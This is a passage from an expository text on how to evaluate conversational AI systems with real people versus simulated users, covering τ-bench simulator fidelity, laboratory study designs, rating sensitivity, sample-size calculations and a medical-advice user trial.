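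These experiments show how models respond to a simulated user, but not whether real people would have behaved like that user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service assistants. A language model plays an airline passenger or an online shopper, following written instructions, for example to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The assistant can look up and change records in a database and has to follow the company's policies. Afterwards, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

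The Carnegie Mellon University team replaced the simulated customer with 451 people hired through Prolific. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Each participant played the customer described in the instructions, then filled in a survey about the assistant. The team also had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks, and GPT-5.2 was the assistant in every conversation.

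To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, the team defined a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big)$$

The four $D$ scores compare behaviour: style of writing ($D_1$), how much information the user gives and when ($D_2$), how the user asks questions and expresses doubt ($D_3$), and signs of frustration or a change of approach ($D_4$). Each is an average of several measures. For a measure with value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the score is

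$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, so its politeness score is $2 \times 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) \times 100$, or 47.6. Very short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, for a score of 6.7. GPT-4o's style score, the average of eight such scores, is 31.5.

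The ECE term compares how often the assistant succeeds. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and compared the success rates with the simulator and with people in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

Here $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of tasks. GPT-4o's ECE of 0.096 means that the two success rates differed by 9.6 percentage points on average, so its term in the index is 90.4. The last term, Eval, is 100 minus the average gap between the simulator's survey ratings and people's, as a percentage of the rating scale. GPT-4o's six terms are 31.5, 84.4, 74.6, 72.4, 90.4 and 73.7, so its index is 71.2.

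| Simulated user | Style | Information | Questions and doubt | Reactions | Ratings | Success-rate gap (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 10.1 | 61.7 |
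| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion, trained to imitate people | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 19.2 | 46.9 |
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators. The three groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is the most a simulator could reasonably be expected to reach. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing a customer. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below GPT-4o-mini, which scored 72.1.

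The index weights its six parts equally, which may not suit every purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's writing was very unlike a person's, and it has one of the lowest scores, but its success-rate gap was as small as the gap between groups of people. GPT-5.1 scores much higher, but its gap was twice as large. A company that only wants to estimate its assistant's success rate would do better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the simulated user.

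### How the simulated customers differed from people

The simulated customers gave away information early. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human participant typed only a name and a postcode when the assistant asked for identification, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it had no order number, later spelled out the order and the refund method, and finished in three turns. The simulators were also too cooperative. When the assistant opened the wrong booking, a participant repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested an alternative.

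The assistant therefore succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with the simulators. That largest gap, 14 points, is several times the sampling error for 495 conversations. The assistant succeeded less often with the four models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty following complicated instructions.

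Simulators also rated assistants too highly. The team studied GPT-5.1 in detail because its ratings were about as accurate as the average simulator's. It overestimated how human-like the assistant seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the assistant's overall performance by 18%, but it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

The results of τ-bench's database check also differed from participants' judgments. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A more realistic simulated customer would not fix this, because the problem is how τ-bench scores the result.

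Asking the simulator to act more like a person did not help much either. On 50 tasks, the team instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human figure of 11%. But the share expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human figure of 6%. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

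### Limits of the comparison

The participants were role-playing, with no real flight or money at stake. Real customers may be angrier, or may explain their problem better because it is their own. All the participants lived in the United States, and 89% named English as their main language. The team also kept only the conversations that a language model judged to be good role-play. In a check on 51 conversations, this model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject careless or uncooperative participants, the remaining ones are more careful and cooperative than a typical group.

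The reaction score is a rough measure because it counts words such as "ridiculous" anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the assistant had just made a mistake. τ-bench has known faults in its tasks and scoring, but these affect the absolute success rates more than the comparison between people and simulators, because both received the same tasks. People talked to only one assistant, so the study cannot show whether simulators would rank several assistants correctly. When the team reran five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, the ranking of the simulators stayed much the same.

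### The range of users

The Dice scores compare averages, which can hide a lack of variety. If half of all customers wrote 5 words per message and the other half wrote 35, a simulator that always wrote 20 would score 100 on message length without resembling any of them. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared the whole range of behaviour. They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an AI assistant. Their method has four steps:

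1. A language model extracts the user's goal from each real conversation, and the simulator pursues the same goal with a new assistant.
2. A language model describes the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation, including how they make requests, provide background and respond to the assistant.
3. A program groups similar descriptions into 500 clusters.
4. The researchers compare the share of real users in each cluster $c$, written $p_c$, with the share of simulated users, $q_c$.

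Fifteen people checked the clusters by looking at sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster, and picking the odd one out. They were right 86.7% of the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time.

One measure of the difference is the forward KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{c=1}^{500} p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The forward divergence from real users' behavior $p$ to the simulator's behavior $q$ is large when real users often do something that the simulator rarely does. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives a divergence that is large when the simulator often does something that real users rarely do. Suppose that half of real users state their whole request at once and half give it in pieces, while a simulator states everything at once 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the forward divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)$, or 0.51. It would be 0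 if the simulator matched real users exactly.

The main results use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which combines both faults. Two samples of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Of the 24 simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users on coding, at 0.246. UserLM-8b came closest on writing, at 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was next, at 0.466. The simulated users talked to a different assistant from the real users, which may explain part of these gaps.

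Mixing two simulators that behave differently matched real users more closely than using either one alone. In the example above, a second simulator that states everything at once only 10% of the time is just as far from real users as the first, but an equal mix of the two matches them exactly. This requires the simulators to err in opposite directions, and Mehri and colleagues found that most simulators behave alike. Mixing also can't add a kind of user that none of the simulators imitates.

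Which simulator is most realistic depends on the task and the measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the general-purpose models in coding and writing but was one of the worse simulated customers in τ-bench. HumanLM-opinion came last in the τ-bench table above but almost tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, at 0.247. A team therefore has to validate its simulator on the kind of conversation its own system handles.

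### Whether the user believes the answer

In question answering, one of the most important reactions is whether the user accepts an answer or checks it. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested whether language models can predict this, using the published results of an experiment called Rel-A.I. In that experiment, 50 people saw only the beginning of an AI's answer, in confident, moderate or hesitant language, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects. The table gives the percentage of people who relied on the AI for college mathematics, and the percentages for two of the models.

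| Language of the answer | People | Qwen2.5 7B | Phi-3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90.1 | 5.2 | 94.8 |
| Moderate | 58.5 | 9.2 | 94.8 |
| Hesitant | 14.6 | 0.0 | 83.3 |

One model chose distrust for almost every answer, and the other chose trust for almost every one. Wang and Hu also tested larger models, using the probability each assigned to the two choices. Mistral Small came closest to the human percentages but was still off by 22.5 points on average. Qwen2.5 72B ranked the 15 combinations of subject and wording in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.87), but its percentages were off by 30.9 points.

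The models were worse at predicting how reliance changes with the subject. Mistral Small's estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average. Assuming no difference between subjects would have given an average error of 4.6 points, and repeating the study with another 50 people would have given an estimated 3.5 points. When the AI sounded confident, people relied on it 6.8 points more often for mathematics than for law, but the difference was 53.6 points for Qwen2.5 72B.

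The audit tested only open-weight models that are now old, so stronger ones may do better. Wang and Hu also had to reconstruct which wording went with which question, because the original study published only the totals. The audit still shows why simulated decisions need to be more than plausible. A simulator that believes too many answers would make a system with confident errors look more harmful than it is, and one that checks every answer would make the same system look safe.

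### What to check with people

Simulation is most useful for finding failures. If an assistant cancels the wrong flight after a simulated passenger corrects it, the developers can read the conversation and fix the fault, just as they could if a real passenger had made the correction. They need to read the conversation because the simulator causes some failures itself. UserLM-8b, for instance, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. A simulation without failures is weaker evidence, because simulated customers who are polite and supply every detail will not provoke the errors that impatient or vague customers do.

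The evidence on ranking systems supports using simulators only to detect large differences. The rule-based simulator of 2020 identified the best system but ranked the other four differently than people did. In the study of flight-ticket sellers described earlier, the simulated customer's scores matched people's much less closely among the better systems. Agreement among several simulators can show that a ranking does not depend on one model's tendencies, but it is weaker evidence about real users because most simulators share the same tendencies.

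Measuring success rates, satisfaction and reliance requires data from people. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and level of difficulty, and reporting whether the systems rank in the same order. They also recommend testing a simulator on different human conversations from those used to improve it, just as researchers keep test data out of training.

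The smaller set of human conversations still has to be large enough to detect the difference between assistants. With 100 human conversations for each of two assistants and success rates around 64%, the difference between them has a standard error of nearly 7 points. The gap would have to be at least about 13 points to be statistically significant, so a few dozen conversations cannot confirm that one assistant is 5 points better than another.

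## Laboratory and crowdsourced sessions

How well a person does with a system depends on the person's skill and the difficulty of the task as well as on the system. In a laboratory or crowdsourced session, researchers can separate these influences because they decide who uses which system for which task.

### Assigning people, tasks and systems

In a between-subjects design, each person uses only one system, so what they learn from one system can't affect how they use another. However, a system looks better if its group contains more skilful people, and individual differences can be large. *Human Question Answering Performance* compared people using a search engine with automatic question-answering systems in a 2007 competition. The average automatic system did about as well as the people, but one person, after five minutes per question, beat the best automatic system by 27%.

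In a within-subjects design, each person uses every system, so their skill helps all the systems equally. Each person does different tasks with each system, because they would remember the answers to a repeated task. People also get quicker with practice and slower with fatigue, which gives systems in some positions in the order an advantage.

Researchers deal with both problems by rotating the order in a Latin square, a grid in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column. Kelly, Kantor and colleagues (2006), in *User-Centered Evaluation of Interactive Question Answering Systems*, used this kind of rotation to compare four systems. The schedule for four of their eight participants was:

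| | Days 1–2 | Days 3–4 | Days 5–6 | Days 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | System 1 | System 3 | System 4 | System 2 |
| Analyst 2 | System 3 | System 1 | System 2 | System 4 |
| Analyst 3 | System 4 | System 2 | System 1 | System 3 |
| Analyst 4 | System 2 | System 4 | System 3 | System 1 |
| Tasks for everyone | A, B | C, D | E, F | G, H |

If the analysts work faster in the last two days, each system benefits once. An easy pair of tasks also helps all four systems equally. The schedule can't show whether analysts did better at the end because of practice or because tasks G and H were easier, but this doesn't affect the comparison of systems.

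A Latin square does not automatically balance which system comes just before which, and an analyst who has just used a poor system may be easier to please. In this square, two analysts move from system 3 to system 1, but none move from system 4 to system 1. The other four analysts followed a different square, and together the two squares include every possible move at least once.

### Eight analysts and four systems

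The participants were intelligence analysts in the US Naval Reserve, who spent their two weeks of annual service on the study. Kelly and colleagues recruited the first eight people to answer an email. The systems were meant for analysts like these, but volunteers who reply quickly may differ from other analysts.

The study compared three question-answering systems with Google. In each two-day block, an analyst used one system to write two short reports on chemical or biological weapons. One task was to write a report to the Secretary of the Navy on a particular country's chemical weapons programme. The analysts searched a fixed collection of documents because changes to the live web would have made the study impossible to repeat. In their jobs, they search confidential government documents.

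Professional analysts had written and checked the tasks, but the descriptions still left out details such as who the report was for and how long it should be. The participants were unsure how to proceed, so after the first two tasks they met to agree on the missing details for each task. People usually know what would satisfy their own needs, but participants given a goal have to guess or be told. A system may therefore need fewer clarifying questions when users write their own questions than it seems to need in the laboratory.

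Kelly and colleagues collected far more measurements than most studies, partly to find out which were worth collecting.

| Measure | What it involved | How useful it was |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 6 questions about each task, 15 about each session and 33 about each system | Told the systems apart on a wide range of qualities; cheap, but tiring after many repetitions |
| NASA Task Load Index | Ratings of mental effort, time pressure, frustration and three other kinds of load, developed for pilots | Sensitive to differences in workload; cheap |
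| Cross-evaluation | Analysts graded one another's reports | Sensitive and reliable; took about 8% of participants' time |
| System logs | Questions asked, documents viewed, text copied | Answered some questions that other methods could not; expensive to build and process |
| Recording software | Keystrokes, windows, web pages and files | Cheap to collect, but usually too costly to analyse |
| Smile and frown buttons | Reactions during the work | Not effective |
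| Interviews and focus groups | Analysts explained their ratings | Most useful to the developers; costly to analyse |

The study had no single winner. The team had listed qualities of a good system, such as reducing mental effort, leading analysts to explore more possibilities and producing better reports. Some systems did well on some of these qualities and poorly on others.

*Questionnaires for eliciting evaluation data from users of interactive question answering* (Kelly, Kantor and colleagues, 2009) later examined the questionnaires more closely, with seven analysts instead of eight. The workload, task and system questionnaires all distinguished the four systems, and the task questionnaire was the most sensitive. But a questionnaire can reliably distinguish systems without measuring how good they are. Each system's developers trained the analysts to use it, some with slides and others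 with scripted exercises, so the ratings may partly reflect differences in training. The rotation can't remove this effect, because each system was always paired with its own training.

### Participants judge one another's reports

Researchers have no reference answer for an open-ended report. Cross-evaluation instead relies on people who have just done the same task. Wacholder, Small and colleagues (2004), in *Designing a Realistic Evaluation of an End-to-end Interactive Question Answering System*, introduced it because standard measures of search quality were impractical for such reports. In the 2006 study it worked as follows:

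1. All the analysts wrote reports on the same task, using different systems.
2. Each analyst read all the reports and graded them on five-point scales for seven criteria, such as covering the important ground, avoiding irrelevant material and reading clearly.
3. Each analyst then sorted the reports from best to worst, and groups of four discussed the rankings until they agreed.

A good report might come from a good system, a skilled analyst or an easy task. Smith and Kantor (2008), in *User Adaptation*, describe a statistical model that separates these influences, which other researchers had already used to evaluate question-answering systems. For user $u$, system $s$, topic $t$ and position $p$ in the order, it treats a measurement $y$ as a sum:

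$$y_{ustp} = \lambda_u + \lambda_s + \lambda_t + \lambda_p + \varepsilon$$

Each $\lambda$ is the contribution of one influence, and $\varepsilon$ is chance. In Smith and Kantor's study of web search times, one search took 9.28 minutes. In their model, 3.55 of those minutes came from the person, 1.99 from the topic and 3.02 from its being the person's first search. The remaining 0.72 minutes reflect the system and chance. Averaging these remainders over all the searches with one system reduces the chance part and gives an estimate of the system's effect.

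*Using cross-evaluation to evaluate interactive QA systems* (Sun, Kantor and Morse, 2011) applied statistical techniques of this kind to participants' judgments. They report that the method gives meaningful measurements with surprisingly few people and without judging in advance which answers or documents are good. Rotation also evens out some grading biases across systems, since a strict grader lowers every system's grades, and analysts who overrate their own reports do so for each system in turn.

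The method has two weaknesses. First, the equation assumes that a system helps by the same amount on every topic and for every person, which may be false. Second, none of the seven criteria measures whether the report is true. Analysts who have researched the same subject will notice some errors, but a fluent report could still get high grades despite a false claim that nobody looked up. This matters more now that language models write fluently even when they are wrong.

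### Better search results that did not help people

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, asked early on whether improvements on fixed test collections help users. In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) first ran recorded queries through several document-ranking methods. On 14 old topics, a method called Okapi scored 81% higher than a simpler baseline on average precision, which measures how close relevant documents are to the top of the list.

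They then recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students in medical informatics. Each person searched for three topics with one ranking method and three with the other. They used the same interface for both methods and had 20 minutes per topic. The tasks were to find lists of items, such as all the countries that import Cuban sugar. People found 39% of the possible items with Okapi and 33% with the baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.23$).

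On these six new topics, Okapi's advantage in the offline test was only 17.6%, almost identical to the users' gain of 18%. The two evaluations agreed on average but disagreed on individual topics. All of the users' gain came from the question about Cuban sugar, where Okapi's offline score was 39% higher. On a question about countries with declining birth rates, its offline score was more than four times the baseline's, but users did no better with it. On two other topics Okapi did worse offline, by 26% and 57%, with no difference for users.

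Hersh and colleagues found a significant interaction between system and topic, meaning that the better ranking helped on some topics and not on others. The additive model above leaves out this interaction. The Cuban sugar question also had far fewer relevant documents than the others, so chance differences in how people search matter more. Six topics are too few to settle the matter, as Hersh and colleagues acknowledge.

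According to Smith and Kantor's account of the data from *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results* (Turpin and Hersh, 2001), people answered the same proportion of questions correctly with the baseline as with the improved system, but entered three times as many queries with the baseline. They appear to have made up for the weaker system by working harder. This explanation has less support on the list-making task, where the difference in the number of queries was not significant.

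Smith and Kantor tested how people search with a deliberately degraded search engine. They had 36 people search on twelve topics each and told them they were using Google. For four of the topics, two-thirds of the people got degraded results. One degraded version always showed results from about the 300th place onwards as if they were the top ones. The people who got degraded results changed how they searched and were as successful as those who got normal results.

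An evaluation that recorded only task success would have shown no difference between the normal and degraded systems. Evaluations should therefore also measure time and the number of queries, since a user who needs three attempts has a worse experience than a user who needs only one. The pay may also have encouraged participants to try harder. Smith and Kantor gave each participant $15 and promised another $40 to whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones. Someone searching for their own purposes might give up sooner.

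People can only compensate for a failure they notice. Search users can see that a list of documents is irrelevant and try again, but a chat assistant's confident wrong answer doesn't look wrong. The result for search engines may therefore not carry over to systems that return a single answer.

### How sensitive ratings of chatbots are

Small talk has no correct answer, so researchers mostly rely on ratings. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared five ways of collecting ratings from paid workers. The workers played a character described in two sentences, and each side took six turns per conversation. The chatbots were versions of BlenderBot and a similar model without BlenderBot's dialogue training, all far weaker than current assistants.

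The team compared the largest BlenderBot with the same model free to give short replies, a much smaller version, and the model trained only on Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of cases in which people preferred the largest BlenderBot, where 50% means no preference.

| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the model without dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
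| Choose between two replies at every turn | 74 | 49 | 93 |
| Read two whole conversations with people and choose | 77 | 56 | 70 |
| Read two conversations in which each chatbot talks to itself and choose | 82 | 55 | 66 |
| Rate every reply of one chatbot | 55 | 59 | 64 |
| Rate one chatbot at the end | 58 | 60 | 71 |

No method was best for all three comparisons. Choosing between replies at every turn made it easy to see that the model without dialogue training gave replies that did not fit the conversation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the poor fit was clearer to someone taking part in the conversation than to someone reading it later. Choosing at every turn showed no difference between the large and small models, and the whole-conversation methods showed only a slight one.

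The table measures sensitivity by how strongly a method favours the largest BlenderBot, which assumes that this model really is the best. That is doubtful in the first column, where the two models differ only in whether they must write at least 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per reply. Placing replies side by side makes the difference in length obvious, so if workers simply like longer replies, the method that looks most sensitive is the one most affected by that bias. The team also dropped early turns and chose the way of counting turns that separated the models most.

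Ratings given at the end of a conversation depended more on later replies than on earlier ones, which Smith and colleagues interpret as a possible bias towards recent impressions. Scores for individual chatbots also varied with the day of collection, perhaps because different workers were available, so the team tested all four models at the same time.

Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, tested four GPT-2-based models in live conversations with 640 paid workers. When workers saw two replies, they selected the first 55% of the time and the second 49% (they could sometimes select both). The researchers randomised the order, so this preference did not systematically favour either model, but it adds noise.

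Asking workers to judge one reply at a time worked worst. They accepted 94% of the replies from the smallest model and 83% to 87% of those from the larger ones. In direct comparisons, however, they chose the larger model trained on the same data over the smallest one 61% of the time. The one-at-a-time test had only 11 to 13 conversations per model, and a worker who accepts everything gives the same ratings as one talking to an excellent chatbot.

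Paid workers have a reason to finish quickly. In one version of the test, anyone who rejected every reply had to write a better one, and some workers apparently accepted poor replies to avoid writing. Liu, Lange and colleagues discarded 26% of conversations because the worker had always picked the same position or typed almost nothing. Unpaid users may be more sincere, but Smith and colleagues note that experiments with them are harder to set up and repeat.

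Raters who do not check the facts, as happened with some QuAC answers, may also reward a reply for being polite, fluent or detailed. Researchers can use ratings only for what users can judge, such as whether a reply was clear, and have separate annotators check the facts. For a task with a definite outcome, researchers can check whether the participant reached the right answer.

### How many sessions a comparison needs

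Suppose users complete a task in 50% of sessions with one assistant and 44% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs this many sessions per system:

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The values $z_{0.975} = 1.96$ and $z_{0.80} = 0.84$ come from the normal distribution. Inserting the success rates gives

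$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.2464 + 0.25)}{0.06^2} \approx 1{,}080$$

With that many sessions, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 percentage points, and an observed gap must exceed 4.2 points to be significant. If the true gap is 6 points, the observed gap will exceed 4.2 about 80% of the time.

The number of sessions needed depends mostly on the size of the gap between systems. About 265 sessions per system are enough to distinguish a 50% success rate from a 38% one. The 2006 study planned 16 sessions per system, which would reliably reveal only a gap of around 45 points in success rate. Grades and questionnaires can reveal smaller differences with so few sessions because they distinguish between two successful reports, and because the rotation removes much of the variation between people and tasks.

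The calculation assumes that each session comes from a different person. If each participant instead completes four tasks with the same assistant, and any two of a person's results have a correlation of 0.2, the number of sessions needed per system rises by a factor of $1 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.6$, to about 1,730. In a within-subjects design, the same correlation reduces the number of people needed. If each person completes one task with each assistant, about 870 people are enough in total, instead of 2,160.

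Liu, Lange and colleagues recommend calculating beforehand how many turns workers should judge. Collecting data until the result is significant does not guarantee enough statistical power, and it produces false positives because a researcher who checks repeatedly will sometimes find a chance difference between two equal systems. They calculated that 196 turns were needed if workers had to choose between two replies, and 667 if workers could accept both or neither. However, the two figures are for different gaps between models. The 196 turns are enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from 50%, which means a 20-point gap between the models (60% to 40%), while the 667 turns are for a 10-point gap.

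They also counted every turn as an independent sample. One of their comparisons had 199 turns from only 20 conversations, so it reflects the preferences of about 20 people. They checked whether winning one turn made a model more likely to win the next and found no consistent effect, but some workers could still have preferred one model's style throughout.

The money and time needed depend on the task. The 2,160 sessions in the example would cost roughly $1,300 to $2,200 at the $0.60 to $1 per conversation that Liu, Lange and colleagues paid. The same number of searches would take participants 720 hours at the 20 minutes per topic that Hersh and colleagues allowed.

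## Trials comparing a model alone with people using it

Researchers can test a model alone and also have people use it on the same tasks, to see how much of the model's ability carries over into its users' results. The most informative trials add a control group that works without the model. Researchers can then compare the groups to see whether the model helps people, and whether people using it do as well as the model alone. The answers to these two questions often differ.

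### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine), ran a trial of this kind with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about symptoms that a person might notice at home, and revised them until all three agreed on which of five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, the patient should choose. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and the researchers merged their lists into one answer key. The underlying conditions included the common cold, gallstones and subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain.

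The team recruited participants through Prolific so that each group resembled the national population, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups talked to a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they considered relevant. The researchers collected 600 answers per group. They also gave each model the full text of every scenario 60 times and asked it the same two questions.

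| | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8 | 55.5 |
| People using one of the models | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |
| Control group | a little under 50 | about 43 |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, which had no model, did better than the people with one. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs, which puts its success rate a little under half. No model made a significant difference to people's choice of action. With 600 answers per group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit of 5 points.

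The gap in naming conditions looks larger than the gap in useful advice because of how answers were scored. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the key, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. When choosing an action, everyone picked one option, and the models alone averaged 56.3%, about 12 points above the best group of users. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users was not significant.

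### Where the right answers disappeared

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations and found at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of those with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. On average, this is about 26 percentage points below the roughly 95% that the models scored alone, and that loss occurred before participants made a decision. Participants then left out the right condition in about half of the cases where the model had mentioned it.

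Participants were also poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants wrote down, 38.7% were correct, so picking from the model's suggestions at random would have worked almost as well.

The team read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could answer. The models made mistakes too. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very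 similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues tested whether two common substitutes for real users could have predicted these failures. The first was a set of 236 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. The models' exam scores were higher than the users' scores on conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than the users' scores on actions in 26. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

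The exam scores were also largely unrelated to how hard people found each scenario. Some of this is noise, because a few scenarios had very few matching questions. For example, only ten questions covered subarachnoid haemorrhage, which gives a standard error of about 13 percentage points at 80% accuracy. But noise does not explain why the exam scores were so much higher overall.

The second substitute was a simulated patient. GPT-4o received a scenario and instructions to behave like a patient without medical knowledge, then consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right action in 57.3%, much better than real people did. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

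To see whether the simulation at least identified the hard scenarios, the team fitted a line predicting people's scores from the simulated ones. For the choice of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so people scored about 2 or 3 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, indicating almost no relation. Each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, and the margins of error (0.25 to 0.51) are consistent with a weak relation but not a dependable one.

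The participants were paid £2.25 each to act out the scenarios, so real patients might behave differently. Real customers might also behave differently from the simulated ones in the τ-bench study. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which a web search works fairly well, and Bean and colleagues note that results could differ for rare ones.

The team tested models from 2024 and collected the conversations between August and October of that year. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether users would benefit. The models already scored 95% on identifying conditions when tested alone, so better medical knowledge could hardly have raised that score. A model would address the failures in the transcripts more directly if it asked for missing symptoms, as a doctor does, and made its main conclusion hard to overlook.

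### Dividing the gap into steps

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed this trial to estimate how much each difference between the test and real use contributed to the fall from 95% to 34%. They write the gap as a sum:

$$R_{\mathcal D}(f) - R_{\mathcal B}(f) = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

Here $R_{\mathcal B}(f)$ is the performance of model $f$ on the benchmark, $R_{\mathcal D}(f)$ is its performance in use, and $\Gamma_a$ is the change that follows when the researchers drop assumption $a$. They dropped the assumptions one after another:

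1. With the doctors' text in a single message, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases.
2. With a single message in the patients' own words, they did so in 83%, a loss of 12 points.
3. With patients' messages over several turns, the figure was 64%, a further loss of 19 points.
4. When people gave the final answer themselves, it was 34%, a further loss of 30 points.

Raman and colleagues call the assumptions behind the second and third steps "task assumptions" because researchers can test them with conversation data alone. Testing the last step's "outcome assumption", that people adopt what the model tells them, requires data on what people decide. Raman and colleagues conclude that a better benchmark could close only about half of the gap. Their 64% is slightly below the 66% to 73% that Bean and colleagues found by searching the conversations for any relevant condition, so the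 shares also depend on the counting method.

The shares depend on the order of the steps as well, because the effect of one change can depend on whether another has already happened. The first two losses involve four possible tests, of which the analysis uses three:

| | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' wording | 95% | unknown |
| Patients' wording | 83% | 64% |

If a test with the doctors' wording spread over several turns scored 85%, switching from single messages to several turns would lower the score by 10 points, and then switching to patients' wording would lower it by another 21. Wording would appear to have the larger effect, whereas in the published order it has the smaller one. If the untested combination scored 70% instead, the turns would account for 25 points and the wording for only 6. The total loss is always 31 points because the starting and final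 scores stay the same. Testing the missing combination would let researchers average the effects over the two orders.

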